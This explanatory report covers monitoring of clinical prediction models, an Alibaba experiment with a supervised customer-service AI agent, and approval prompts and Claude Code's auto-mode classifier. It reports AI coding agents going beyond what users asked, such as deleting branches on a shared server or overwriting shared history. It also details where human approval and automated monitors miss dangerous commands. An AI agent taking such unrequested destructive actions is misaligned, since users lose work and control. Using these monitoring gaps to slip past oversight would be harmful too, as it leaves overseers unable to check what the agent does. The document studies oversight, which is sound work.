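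A second version of the model, retrained after every ten patients, triggered no alarm. However, it scored only 0.63 for ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can predict the average rate correctly and still be poor at identifying the patients who need treatment.

### Six ways to monitor the same score

In a later causal analysis, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared designs for monitoring a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. After seeing the predicted risk, a clinician either books a follow-up appointment or discharges the patient without one. The team considered three definitions of failure:

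- The model's predictions are right too rarely on average.
- They are right too rarely within a particular group of patients.
- The predicted risks are too extreme for some group.

The researchers tried each definition on data from clinicians who chose freely and on data from patients they randomly assigned to follow-up or no follow-up. They ran the resulting six designs and a naive monitor in twelve simulated settings.

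The naive monitor used a record of who received follow-up, but it did not adjust the rates in each group for why some patients received it. It was the fastest to detect a problem when the model failed for the whole population, but this was partly because follow-up had already reduced readmissions among high-risk patients, which made the model look worse from the day it went into use. In other settings, the monitor was among the slowest. Checkers therefore need to account for why some patients received treatment, as well as record who received it.

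Among the designs that adjusted for the effect of treatment, the one that looked for overly extreme predictions was consistently the most powerful. Its alarms are harder to interpret, though, because they may come from a small group of patients for whom the model was never accurate.

Random assignment sped up detection when the error affected patients with follow-up appointments, because it gave more patients an appointment. But it slowed detection when the error affected patients without follow-up, since clinicians who chose freely already left most patients without an appointment. A hospital would therefore have to guess where a fault is likely to appear before deciding whether randomisation is worthwhile.

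The same analysis lists biases that the simulation left out. For instance, a hospital may readmit an emergency patient more readily because an earlier score labelled her high-risk, so the score can help cause the readmission it predicted.

### Predictions that harm patients and still look accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious version of this problem. In its hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, so the hospital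 is withholding treatment from the patients who would benefit more.

In an invented example, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. For patients with fast-growing tumours, the figure is 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without. When everyone was treated, the two groups' survival rates differed by 20 percentage points. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated, and the gap grows to 40 points. The model therefore separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, even though 20 more in every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

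Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. Under their assumptions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after clinicians start using it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment made no difference. This is the RR = 1 case from the formula. Continued accuracy can therefore be a warning sign that the score isn't improving outcomes. A score may also become less accurate because its use prevented harm, so a hospital that judged it by accuracy alone could withdraw a beneficial score.

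The theory covers a simple setting, in which a single yes-or-no characteristic determines the prediction and clinicians had previously treated either everyone or nobody. In that setting, a checker can work out whether a model helped or harmed patients if they know the earlier treatment policy, the kind of outcome predicted and the change in the model's ability to separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients. So the record also needs to include what clinicians did before the model was introduced.

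### Retraining on outcomes that treatment has changed

A data team that sees harm in 18.75% of patients where its score predicted 30% may retrain the model, mistaking the benefit of treatment for a prediction error. The new version predicts a risk of 18.75% for such patients. If the hospital treats only those above 20%, clinicians stop treating them, and 30% suffer the harm again.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this effect in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023). According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), they used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions and models that predicted death or acute kidney injury. After one retraining, the mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of surviving patients it correctly leaves unflagged, so more patients would receive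 false alarms.

In simulations, using one model also made others less accurate. A new mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if the hospital had already been using a kidney model, because treatment prompted by the kidney model had altered the data. When the hospital introduced both at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Real losses would depend on how often clinicians act on the predictions.

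Vaid and colleagues recommend recording how and when predictions influence clinical decisions, because most proposed remedies depend on that information. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid calls on health systems to track the people affected by predictions. The simulation shows why a data team would need such records, but it did not test whether having them would prevent the losses.

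### Learning from clinicians' overrides

A newer proposal would use the records to improve the recommendations themselves. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, suggest that an AI system for chronic illness should learn from cases in which clinicians change or reject its advice. Each record would hold:

- the patient's condition and the system's recommendation;
- the clinician's identity, response and actual treatment choice;
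- the payment arrangement, which can influence that choice;
- the patient's later outcome.

This is close to a full intervention record, although it has no separate field for the expected result.

The main difficulty is that doctors override advice for different reasons. They may know something that is missing from the chart, disagree with the advice, lack time, follow a local rule or feel unable to carry out the treatment. In one hypothetical case, 35 of 50 doctors reject a recommended heart drug because they are unsure how to start it. A system that treated every override as a correction would stop recommending a good drug. Singh and colleagues therefore give more weight to clinicians who the system estimates are more capable in that field. They warn that if these clinicians share a bias, the weighting will amplify it.

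They also point out that override records cannot show when the system was wrong to drop a recommendation, because nobody can accept or reject a recommendation it no longer makes. They suggest occasionally bringing back recommendations that the system now ranks low and checking them against guidelines and known cases.

No test of the proposal has been published. Singh and colleagues derived it from work on a single live platform and say that validation is under way and will be reported separately. They accept that comparing the outcomes of accepted and overridden advice requires causal methods, because a patient who went to hospital after an override might have gone there anyway.

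### Patients who would have improved anyway

Even a complete record can mislead if staff select patients when their readings are at their worst. Many measurements vary from day to day, and an unusually bad reading tends to be followed by a more ordinary one (regression to the mean).

Imagine 300 patients whose true blood pressure is 150. On any given day, each is equally likely to have a reading of 140, 150 or 160. A program flags the 100 or so patients with a reading of 160. At the next visit, their readings average about 150, even without treatment. If the record gives 160 as the starting value, a useless drug given between the two visits would appear to have lowered their blood pressure by about 10 points.

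The retailer from the earlier example would have the same problem if it moved stock only after its worst month for late deliveries. A checker can reduce the error by recording several readings from before the decision, or by taking another reading after flagging the patient and using it as the starting value. A comparison group helps only if its members also had a bad reading, because typical readings would not be expected to improve on their own.

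### How many cases a check needs

Small numbers can hide a real failure. Suppose a treatment used to succeed in 80% of cases and the rate has fallen to 70%. The number of followed-up cases needed to detect the fall is approximately:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 109

Using 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a test that looks only for a fall, and using 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With 20 cases, that chance is at most about one in three. Detecting a smaller fall, from 80% to 75%, takes about 418 cases.

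These numbers apply only if the hospital knows the old rate precisely. If it has to estimate that rate from a comparison group, it needs about 230 cases in each group. The formula is also meant for a single test at the end. A checker who repeats the test after every new patient will eventually get a false alarm by chance, which is why the limit on a cumulative-sum chart covers the whole monitoring period.

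Treatment makes the shortage worse. If 75% of flagged patients receive treatment, the hospital must flag 436 to have 109 untreated patients. If 95% receive it, the hospital must flag 2,180. Even with the 50 untreated patients in the first example, a true rate of 30% could easily produce an observed rate from about 17% to 43%. That range includes the 18.75% expected from the score that overpredicts, so the record can distinguish the cases in principle but would need more patients to do so reliably.

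### Withholding recommendations at random

A hospital could create a fair comparison group by hiding the score for some randomly chosen flagged patients. Clinicians would still examine these patients and treat anyone they thought needed it. The difference in outcomes between the two groups would measure the effect of showing the score, without assumptions about how clinicians choose whom to treat. It would not directly measure the risk without treatment, because clinicians would still treat some of the patients whose scores were hidden.

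In their preprint, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) recommend a trial that randomly assigns clinicians to have access to the model or not. They prefer this to comparing outcomes before and after the model is introduced, because other policies may have changed in the meantime. Randomizing clinicians rather than patients also prevents a doctor from applying what she learns from one patient's score to another patient whose score is hidden.

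The ethical objection to the trial is that the hospital may be withholding a warning that would have prevented serious harm. In the earlier example, suppose clinicians treat 75% of flagged patients when they see the score and 40% when they don't. The rate of harm would be 18.75% with the score and 24% without it. Detecting that difference, with the same chances of error as before, would take about 750 patients in each group. About 39 more patients in the group without the score would be harmed than if clinicians had seen it. Without the trial, however, the hospital would not know whether the score prevented harm, and it might withdraw a useful score or keep using a worthless one for years.

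The objection to randomly withholding a score is strongest when earlier research has shown a benefit. Feng and colleagues mention a warning system for sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) that reduced deaths in hospital, and it would be hard to justify hiding those warnings just to simplify monitoring. They treat random withholding as an option only where it is ethical. The case for withholding is better when experts disagree about whether a score helps, or when a hospital can't introduce the score everywhere at once and chooses the first wards by lot. An ethics committee can also set a rule for stopping early if one group does clearly worse.

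### Whether anyone has tested the records themselves

No published study appears to have compared the same decisions with and without intervention records, so the evidence that records help to detect failure is indirect. The formula shows that some failures can't be detected without knowing who received treatment, and the simulations show that a monitor can give wrong results when it ignores how clinicians chose which patients to treat. Neither shows that hospital staff who keep these records notice more failures, since staff may leave fields blank or never look at the records.

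This would be fairly simple to test directly. Researchers could collect past cases in which they know whether the recommendation, the approval or the treatment failed, and mix them with cases in which nothing went wrong. They could then randomly assign reviewers to see either the full record or only the outcome, and count the failures each group finds and the sound decisions it wrongly blames. If reviewers found 50% of the failures without the record and 60% with it, the study would need about 300 failed cases in each group to detect the difference reliably.

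## Customer service at Alibaba: repeat contacts as a sign of failure

Customers whose problems remain will often get in touch again, so a customer-service department has a more direct sign of failure than a hospital, which may never see the harm that a treatment prevented. In August 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba used repeat contacts as a sign of failure in a randomised experiment with an AI agent on its shopping platform Taobao. The results came out in May 2026. Workers supervised the agent and could take over a chat, but they did not approve each reply before the customer read it. The experiment therefore tests supervision and the outcome check, but can't show whether approval improves decisions.

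### How the experiment worked

Taobao's customer service has 38,000 gig workers for 380 million daily users, according to *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, a Tuck School of Business article on the experiment and one of its researchers, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu. Software sorts incoming chats by whether the AI agent can handle them. Only 5.8% of the chats in the data were eligible, and more than half of those the agent took on were about payments. The agent works out the problem from the customer's order and earlier chats, asks follow-up questions and applies a remedy from Alibaba's standard procedures.

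Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent in eligible chats and answer the ineligible ones themselves. Another 345 workers answered every chat without the agent. The software labelled chats as eligible or ineligible in both groups, so the researchers could compare the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled alone. The system that assigns chats to workers did not change. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the 17-day test, which show each worker's earlier performance.

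Two algorithms monitor the agent's chats. One looks for frustration or distrust in the customer's messages, and the other for requests the agent can't deal with. When either finds a problem, it escalates the chat to the supervising worker, who handles it to the end. Workers can also take over without an alert. On average they had about three chats open at once, so they were unlikely to read everything the agent wrote.

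### What a repeat contact measures

In this experiment, a repeat contact meant that the customer came back about the same issue within seven days, which happened after 43% of chats. A customer who returns within this observation window in effect reopens the case.

Many of these repeat contacts probably did not reflect a failure in the chat. A customer may want to know when an approved refund will arrive, or may hope that another worker will reverse a correct refusal. Sometimes the worker did everything Alibaba's rules allowed, but no permitted remedy would have satisfied the customer.

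How soon a customer returns can help to explain why they came back. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied an earlier Taobao experiment in which workers could send, edit or ignore messages drafted by AI. Among the workers with the best previous ratings, using the drafts raised the rate of returns within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points. Later returns, up to three days, rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. These workers also replied more slowly towards the end of chats and spent more time in other chats. Ni and colleagues suspect that the drafts disrupted how these workers handled several customers at once, so a quick return may mean that the conversation broke down rather than that the remedy was wrong.

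Counting repeat contacts also misses customers who give up. In an invented example, workers leave 50 of every 100 problems unsolved, and 80% of those customers return. An AI agent leaves 60 unsolved, but more of its customers give up, so only two thirds return. Both produce 40 repeat contacts, although the AI has solved fewer problems. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, warn that users who fail silently are the first to leave, and therefore do not count it as a success when a user doesn't return.

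Ren and Ahn's own data come from a business-analysis agent that their team runs. When users came back after a failed session, they repeated the same request 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.4% after a successful one. This supports using repeated requests as a sign of failure, but software can easily miss a repeat if the user rewords it. Ren and Ahn also tested a rule for detecting repeats within a session against a language model's labels. The rule was right about 94% of the repeats it flagged, but it found only 46% of all repeats.

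Ratings have different weaknesses. Only 17% of the Taobao chats received one, on a scale from 1 to 5, and customers with strong feelings may be more likely to leave one. The share of chats with ratings was similar in both groups of workers, which makes a distorted comparison less likely, but different kinds of customers could still have rated each group. A rating also mixes the quality of the answer with the customer's feelings about it, so someone whose refund was rightly refused may still give one star.

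### What each measure shows on its own

In the chats that the AI could handle, the researchers report that using the agent cut the average duration by 16.8% and lowered ratings by 0.412 points. They found no statistically significant change in repeat contacts. A manager who looked at only one measure could reach any of these conclusions:

| Measure | Effect of using the agent | What a manager might conclude |
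|---|---|---|
| Duration of eligible chats | Down 16.8% | The agent should handle more chats |
| Repeat contacts after eligible chats | Up 2.3 percentage points, not significant | The agent solves problems about as well as people do |
| Ratings of eligible chats | Down 0.412 points | People should take these chats back |
| Ratings of all chats | Up 0.055 points, not significant | Customers have not noticed a difference |

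The result for repeat contacts does not rule out a substantial increase. Its standard error of 1.5 percentage points gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of about 5.2. The AI may have made no difference, or it may have sent about five more customers in every hundred back for help. When the researchers repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points.

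The overall rating does not show the fall because 94.2% of chats were ineligible for the agent, and people answered these entirely by themselves. Ratings in the ineligible chats rose by 0.091 points, which outweighed a much larger decline in the eligible ones, and duration fell by 1.8%. Workers with an AI agent switched away from ineligible chats slightly less often, which may have helped them to concentrate. Alibaba should count this improvement as a benefit of the agent, but it did not help the customers whose chats the AI handled.

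Ratings and repeat contacts can also diverge when the AI improves the service. In the earlier experiment, giving workers AI drafts raised ratings by 0.042 points but left repeat contacts within three days unchanged, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. Ni and colleagues point out that the drafts gave workers no new remedies or extra authority. Better wording could make a customer happier without changing whether she received her refund. They recommend judging such tools by both kinds of measure.

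Repeat contacts sometimes fall as more conversations are closed without a human. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized test of a new AI agent at the company T-Tech against its older scripted bot, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The share of conversations closed without a human rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. This could have meant that the new agent was better at getting rid of customers, so the team also tracked repeat contacts within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Experts who reviewed a sample of conversations found at least one error in 9.3% of the new agent's, compared with 25.9% of the bot's.

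The expert review is especially useful because it doesn't depend on the customer returning or leaving a rating. However, a reviewer may approve an answer that did not solve the customer's problem. For refunds, a company could check its payment records to see whether the money arrived. For other problems, it could contact a random sample of customers who never came back.

### Chats with and without a human takeover

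The researchers divided the chats that the agent began into four groups and compared each with similar chats that people had handled throughout. They calculated the changes in duration on a logarithmic scale and read the results directly as percentages, which works only for small changes. They report a fall of 64.6% for chats without a takeover, for example, but the correct conversion is about 48%. The table uses converted figures. (The 16.8% reported for all eligible chats becomes 15.5%.)

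| What happened in the chat | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contacts (percentage points) | Rating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6, not significant | −0.858 |
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4, not significant | −0.007, not significant |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.928 |
| Takeover started by the worker | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2, significant only at the 10% level | −0.524 |

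When the request was too difficult for the AI agent, workers could rescue the chat, but it took extra time. When the algorithm escalated a chat because the customer was frustrated or distrustful, ratings and repeat contacts were both much worse than in the comparison chats. When workers took over on their own initiative, ratings were lower, but there were possibly fewer repeat contacts. The evidence for that drop in repeat contacts is weak, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6.9 points to a rise of about 0.5.

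The emotional escalations account for a fairly small part of the overall fall in ratings, although they are the most striking failures. If each group's change is weighted by its share of chats, about two thirds of the fall comes from chats with no takeover. The researchers attribute the low ratings in that group to the AI's communication style, because its customers returned no more often than those served by people. Some customers may also have given up quietly, which would produce the pattern in the table: a short chat, a poor rating and no repeat contact. A better system for rescuing angry customers would not help those who disliked the AI's manner or left without complaining.

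### What the matching can and cannot show

Alibaba assigned workers to the two groups at random, so the comparison of all eligible chats is randomised. The comparisons in the second table are not, because whether a chat escalated depended on what the customer, the agent and the worker did after it began.

To deal with this, the researchers matched each of 11,069 chats that the agent began to a chat that a worker in the other group handled alone. They chose the matches based on the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message. This removes many initial differences, but a first message can't show how a customer will react to bad news later in the chat.

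In an invented example, 100 customers send equally calm first messages. Ten of them have problems that would make anyone angry, and 70% of those ten will contact customer service again no matter who serves them. Of the other 90, 40% will do so, which makes the average for all 100 customers 43%. If the algorithm escalates the ten angry customers and the researchers match them with typical customers who sent similar first messages, repeat contacts will appear to be 27 points higher after an escalation, even though neither the AI nor the takeover caused any of the difference. The 6-point rise actually measured may partly reflect harder cases.

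The same problem biases the comparison in the AI's favour for chats without a takeover. By definition, this group excludes the AI's visibly troubled chats, but the researchers could not identify and exclude the equivalent chats handled by people. The AI's easier chats may therefore have been compared with a more ordinary mixture. This makes the similar rate of repeat contacts less impressive and the sharp fall in ratings more convincing, since ratings fell even though the comparison favoured the AI.

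The comparison could misstate the benefit of takeovers started by workers. It exaggerates the benefit if workers stepped in when they thought they could save a chat, and understates it if they chose the most difficult chats.

### Whether workers took over too late

The researchers think that timing explains much of the difference between the groups. Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, after the customer's frustration had built up, while technical escalations and takeovers started by workers came earlier. The study's averages suggest that customers had roughly seven exchanges with the AI before an emotional escalation, about three before a technical one, and between three and four before a worker stepped in unprompted.

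The researchers also argue that workers made less effort once a customer was angry. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation and about 10 after either of the other kinds of takeover. A language model that scored the transcripts rated workers lower after emotional escalations for seeking information, offering solutions and taking the initiative, but not for empathy. In the Tuck School of Business article, Lu says workers try less because they know how hard it is to win back an angry customer. Psychologists call this learned helplessness, a passive state in which people believe their actions make no difference.

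This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The difference is only about one message in ten. A worker who joins late may need to ask fewer questions because the customer has already given the AI the details, and an angry customer may leave before the worker can do much. The researchers inferred the workers' motives from the workers' messages and reply times. Workers also accounted for a smaller share of the exchanges in these chats (43%, compared with 65% after technical escalations), but this is partly because they joined late, so it adds little evidence of reduced effort.

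A direct test would be to make the frustration alarm more sensitive for a random half of the agent's chats. If late takeovers cause the poor results, that half should have better ratings and fewer repeat contacts. The comparison would have to include every chat in each half, even those that never escalated, or the selection problem would return. The test would also show how much extra work earlier alarms create, because workers would have to take over some chats that the AI could have finished much faster.

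Alibaba could instead give some workers the sole job of supervising the AI, which might help them notice frustration sooner. Lu worries about the morale of workers who would spend all day with angry customers, and suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for them. Alibaba could also lose the higher ratings in ineligible chats, since those came from workers who did both jobs.

Better records would help with this choice. Alibaba's data label the algorithm's escalations as technical or emotional, but do not show why a worker took over a chat. The researchers read some of the chats that workers took over, and both kinds of problem seemed to be involved. If workers recorded a reason each time, Alibaba could compare early and late takeovers among customers who were already frustrated, instead of comparing frustrated customers with a mixed group.

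## Coding agents: what approval prompts catch

Coding agents write software and run commands on a developer's computer, and they often stop to ask for approval first. Alibaba's AI agent, by contrast, replied to customers without waiting for approval, though workers could take over a chat. Users of coding agents may approve dozens of commands a day, so researchers can test directly whether people notice a dangerous one. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic also searched records of finished sessions for harm that nobody had stopped.

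### How a coding agent asks for permission

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent pauses before it runs a command and shows the developer a prompt. An example in Anthropic's documentation has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command ("npm test") and four options. The developer can approve the command once, approve it and all similar commands from then on, approve it and leave later decisions to an automated check, or refuse.

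An approval prompt shows the command, and the developer has to work out what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports examined in the paper, 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information, and 80 involved actions that went ahead without a prompt, often because users had grown tired of answering prompts.

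The automated check is called auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, run immediately, as do edits inside the project folder, which developers can review and undo. Other actions, such as most shell commands, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow each one. It first makes a quick decision that favours blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, return control to the person.

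In auto mode, a program checks risky actions before they run, while the developer supervises. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release extended the default to every plan.

### What a high approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone doesn't prove that they do, since most of the commands are probably safe.

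About 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off all approval prompts or told it to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Almost half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and most of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run nearly anything. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat it as a lasting preference.

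Developers who check code carefully may still be careless about commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. Code review can also miss the effects of a command, because an agent that reads a password file or deletes data may leave no trace in the code it submits.

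### A dangerous command among routine prompts

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposed testing reviewers by planting bad requests, and Anthropic did this in a coding study. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same ones (89%).

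Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone. The testers caught only about 5% of the commands it missed. They might have done better if they had seen only a few prompts that the classifier had already screened, or worse if they had assumed that anything reaching them was safe.

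The conditions of the test probably affected the result. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a developer whose company depends on the system, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas in real work the danger often depends on context. For example, deleting a folder may be what the user wants, or it may destroy a week's work.

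Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers trust auto mode, so an independent replication would be valuable. But even if developers working on their own code caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop about 54%, compared with the classifier's 89%. The study is good evidence that people often miss a rare dangerous command among routine ones, but weaker evidence about how often they do so at work.

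It also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer could block every dangerous command by refusing everything, and Anthropic does not say how often the testers or the classifier refused safe commands in this study. In the company's earlier evaluation, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

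In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. A developer who reads the approval prompt has an advantage over the classifier because she knows what she meant by her request. The testers had little chance to use that advantage on the planted commands.

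The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through (Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers use). That advice relies on people paying more attention when a mistake would be serious, which is plausible, but the study did not test it.

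### Approval fatigue

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not fall. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests accumulate. Fatigue adds to the automation bias that can affect even a first request. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mainly those who clicked fastest, the fall would partly reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

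In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend over months among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and the average number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell during the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient about all code.

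Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, but acknowledge that they did not measure the code's quality. If the agents improved, more approvals and fewer comments would be the right response. The planted commands avoid this ambiguity because all of them were dangerous.

People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked about 60% of the seven, while an automated reviewer blocked about 54%. Bad actions were common in Yan's test and the day was short, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command in a long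 series of routine ones. Most developers probably work in conditions closer to those Anthropic's testers faced.

### Searching finished sessions for harm

Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, and again on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, a reversible change to a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible damage to a whole company scored 10.

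The second scale matters because deleting data is not a failure if the user wanted it gone. In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to remove some test accounts, and it proposes a command that would also delete real customers' accounts. She approves the command because it looks like what she asked for. A grader who reads the whole session can find the failure she missed by comparing her request with what the agent did, and can record it as serious harm that she did not request.

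Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm (severity 7 or above) that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says manual sessions did worse at every severity level it tested.

This comparison is weaker than the planted-command study because auto mode was still optional and users were not randomly assigned to it. If developers followed the advice to review production changes themselves, manual sessions would include more work on live systems, where a mistake is more likely to score 7 or above. Manual approval could then look worse because people used it for riskier work.

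The sample is also a problem, because the rate of harm among flagged sessions depends on how many harmless sessions the software flags. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 6 of which contain serious unrequested harm. If the software flags those 6 plus 94 harmless sessions in manual mode, the rate is 6%. If it flags the 6 plus 244 harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate is 2.4%, although the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic does not publish how many sessions each mode had or how many were flagged, so outsiders can't rule out this effect. Both groups also leave out any harmful sessions that the software didn't flag.

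The company also gives no figures on how often the grading model agreed with human graders. If the grading model misses some of the same harm that the classifier let through, auto mode will look safer than it is. A company could check this by having engineers grade a random sample of sessions without knowing which mode each one used.

Despite these weaknesses, the exercise shows how records can be used to find failures that approval missed, even if the measured gap between the two modes is wrong. It doesn't show how many of the harmful actions a person approved individually, since some may have gone ahead under a rule the user had set earlier. Recording how each action was approved would distinguish inattentive clicks from overly broad rules. Anthropic also doesn't describe telling the affected users or reopening their work. Few developers keep records that would allow such a search. In the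 survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

### Whether fewer, larger approvals would help

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. One explanation is that plans arrive less often and are easier to understand than commands. This might seem to favor replacing many small approvals with a single approval of a plan.

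However, the 39% shows only that people push back more. A developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design, forgot to mention a requirement or has changed her mind. Nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were faulty, or how many faulty plans people approved. Planting a harmful step in some plans, as Anthropic did with commands, would show how often people approve faulty ones.

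A plan also can't show everything the agent will later do. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A plan to "clean up old branches" would have sounded harmless because the problem was visible only in the command.

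When people approve an agent's actions less often, errors can build up between checks. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, asked 48 people to monitor agents and repair their mistakes. People finished 13.54% faster with a few well-placed checkpoints than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the checkpoints. The experiment measured time and preference, so it doesn't show whether checkpoints help people catch dangerous actions.

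Reducing the number of prompts did not improve detection in Yan's experiment. Some participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves, and they approved many actions they should have refused. They blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who decided on every action.

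Larger approvals may still help if they give people something they can judge. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to sensitive files without scrutiny. This is a correlation in self-reported behavior, and careful people may just do both. A sensible design would let the classifier handle routine commands and show a person only the few that are irreversible or affect live systems, with a plain description of what each will change. There appears to be no published test of whether people catch more problems under such a design.

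### Double the output, with a steady rate of reverts

Software companies also approve the finished code, usually through a colleague's review of a pull request. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review at a company whose technology chief in June 2025 set a target of doubling output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

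By April 2026, active developers were each producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Part of that rise came from company-wide changes. The researchers compared developers with their own earlier output, adjusted for those changes, and estimated the gain linked to AI at about 1.46 times. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so this estimate may partly reflect other differences.

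Human review did not keep up:

| | Before the rise in AI use | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged into the main code | 91% | 85% |

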